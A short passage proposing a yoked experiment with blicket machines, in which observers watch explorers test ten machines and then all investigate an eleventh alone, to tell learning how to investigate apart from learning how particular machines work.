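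A yoked comparison with blicket machines could test the same thing. Samiei and colleagues' observers never tested a machine themselves, but a new study could have explorers investigate ten machines while observers watched, and then have everyone investigate an eleventh alone. If the observers made more mistakes than the explorers about the first ten machines but chose equally informative tests on the eleventh, they would have learned how to investigate without fully learning how the first ten worked.
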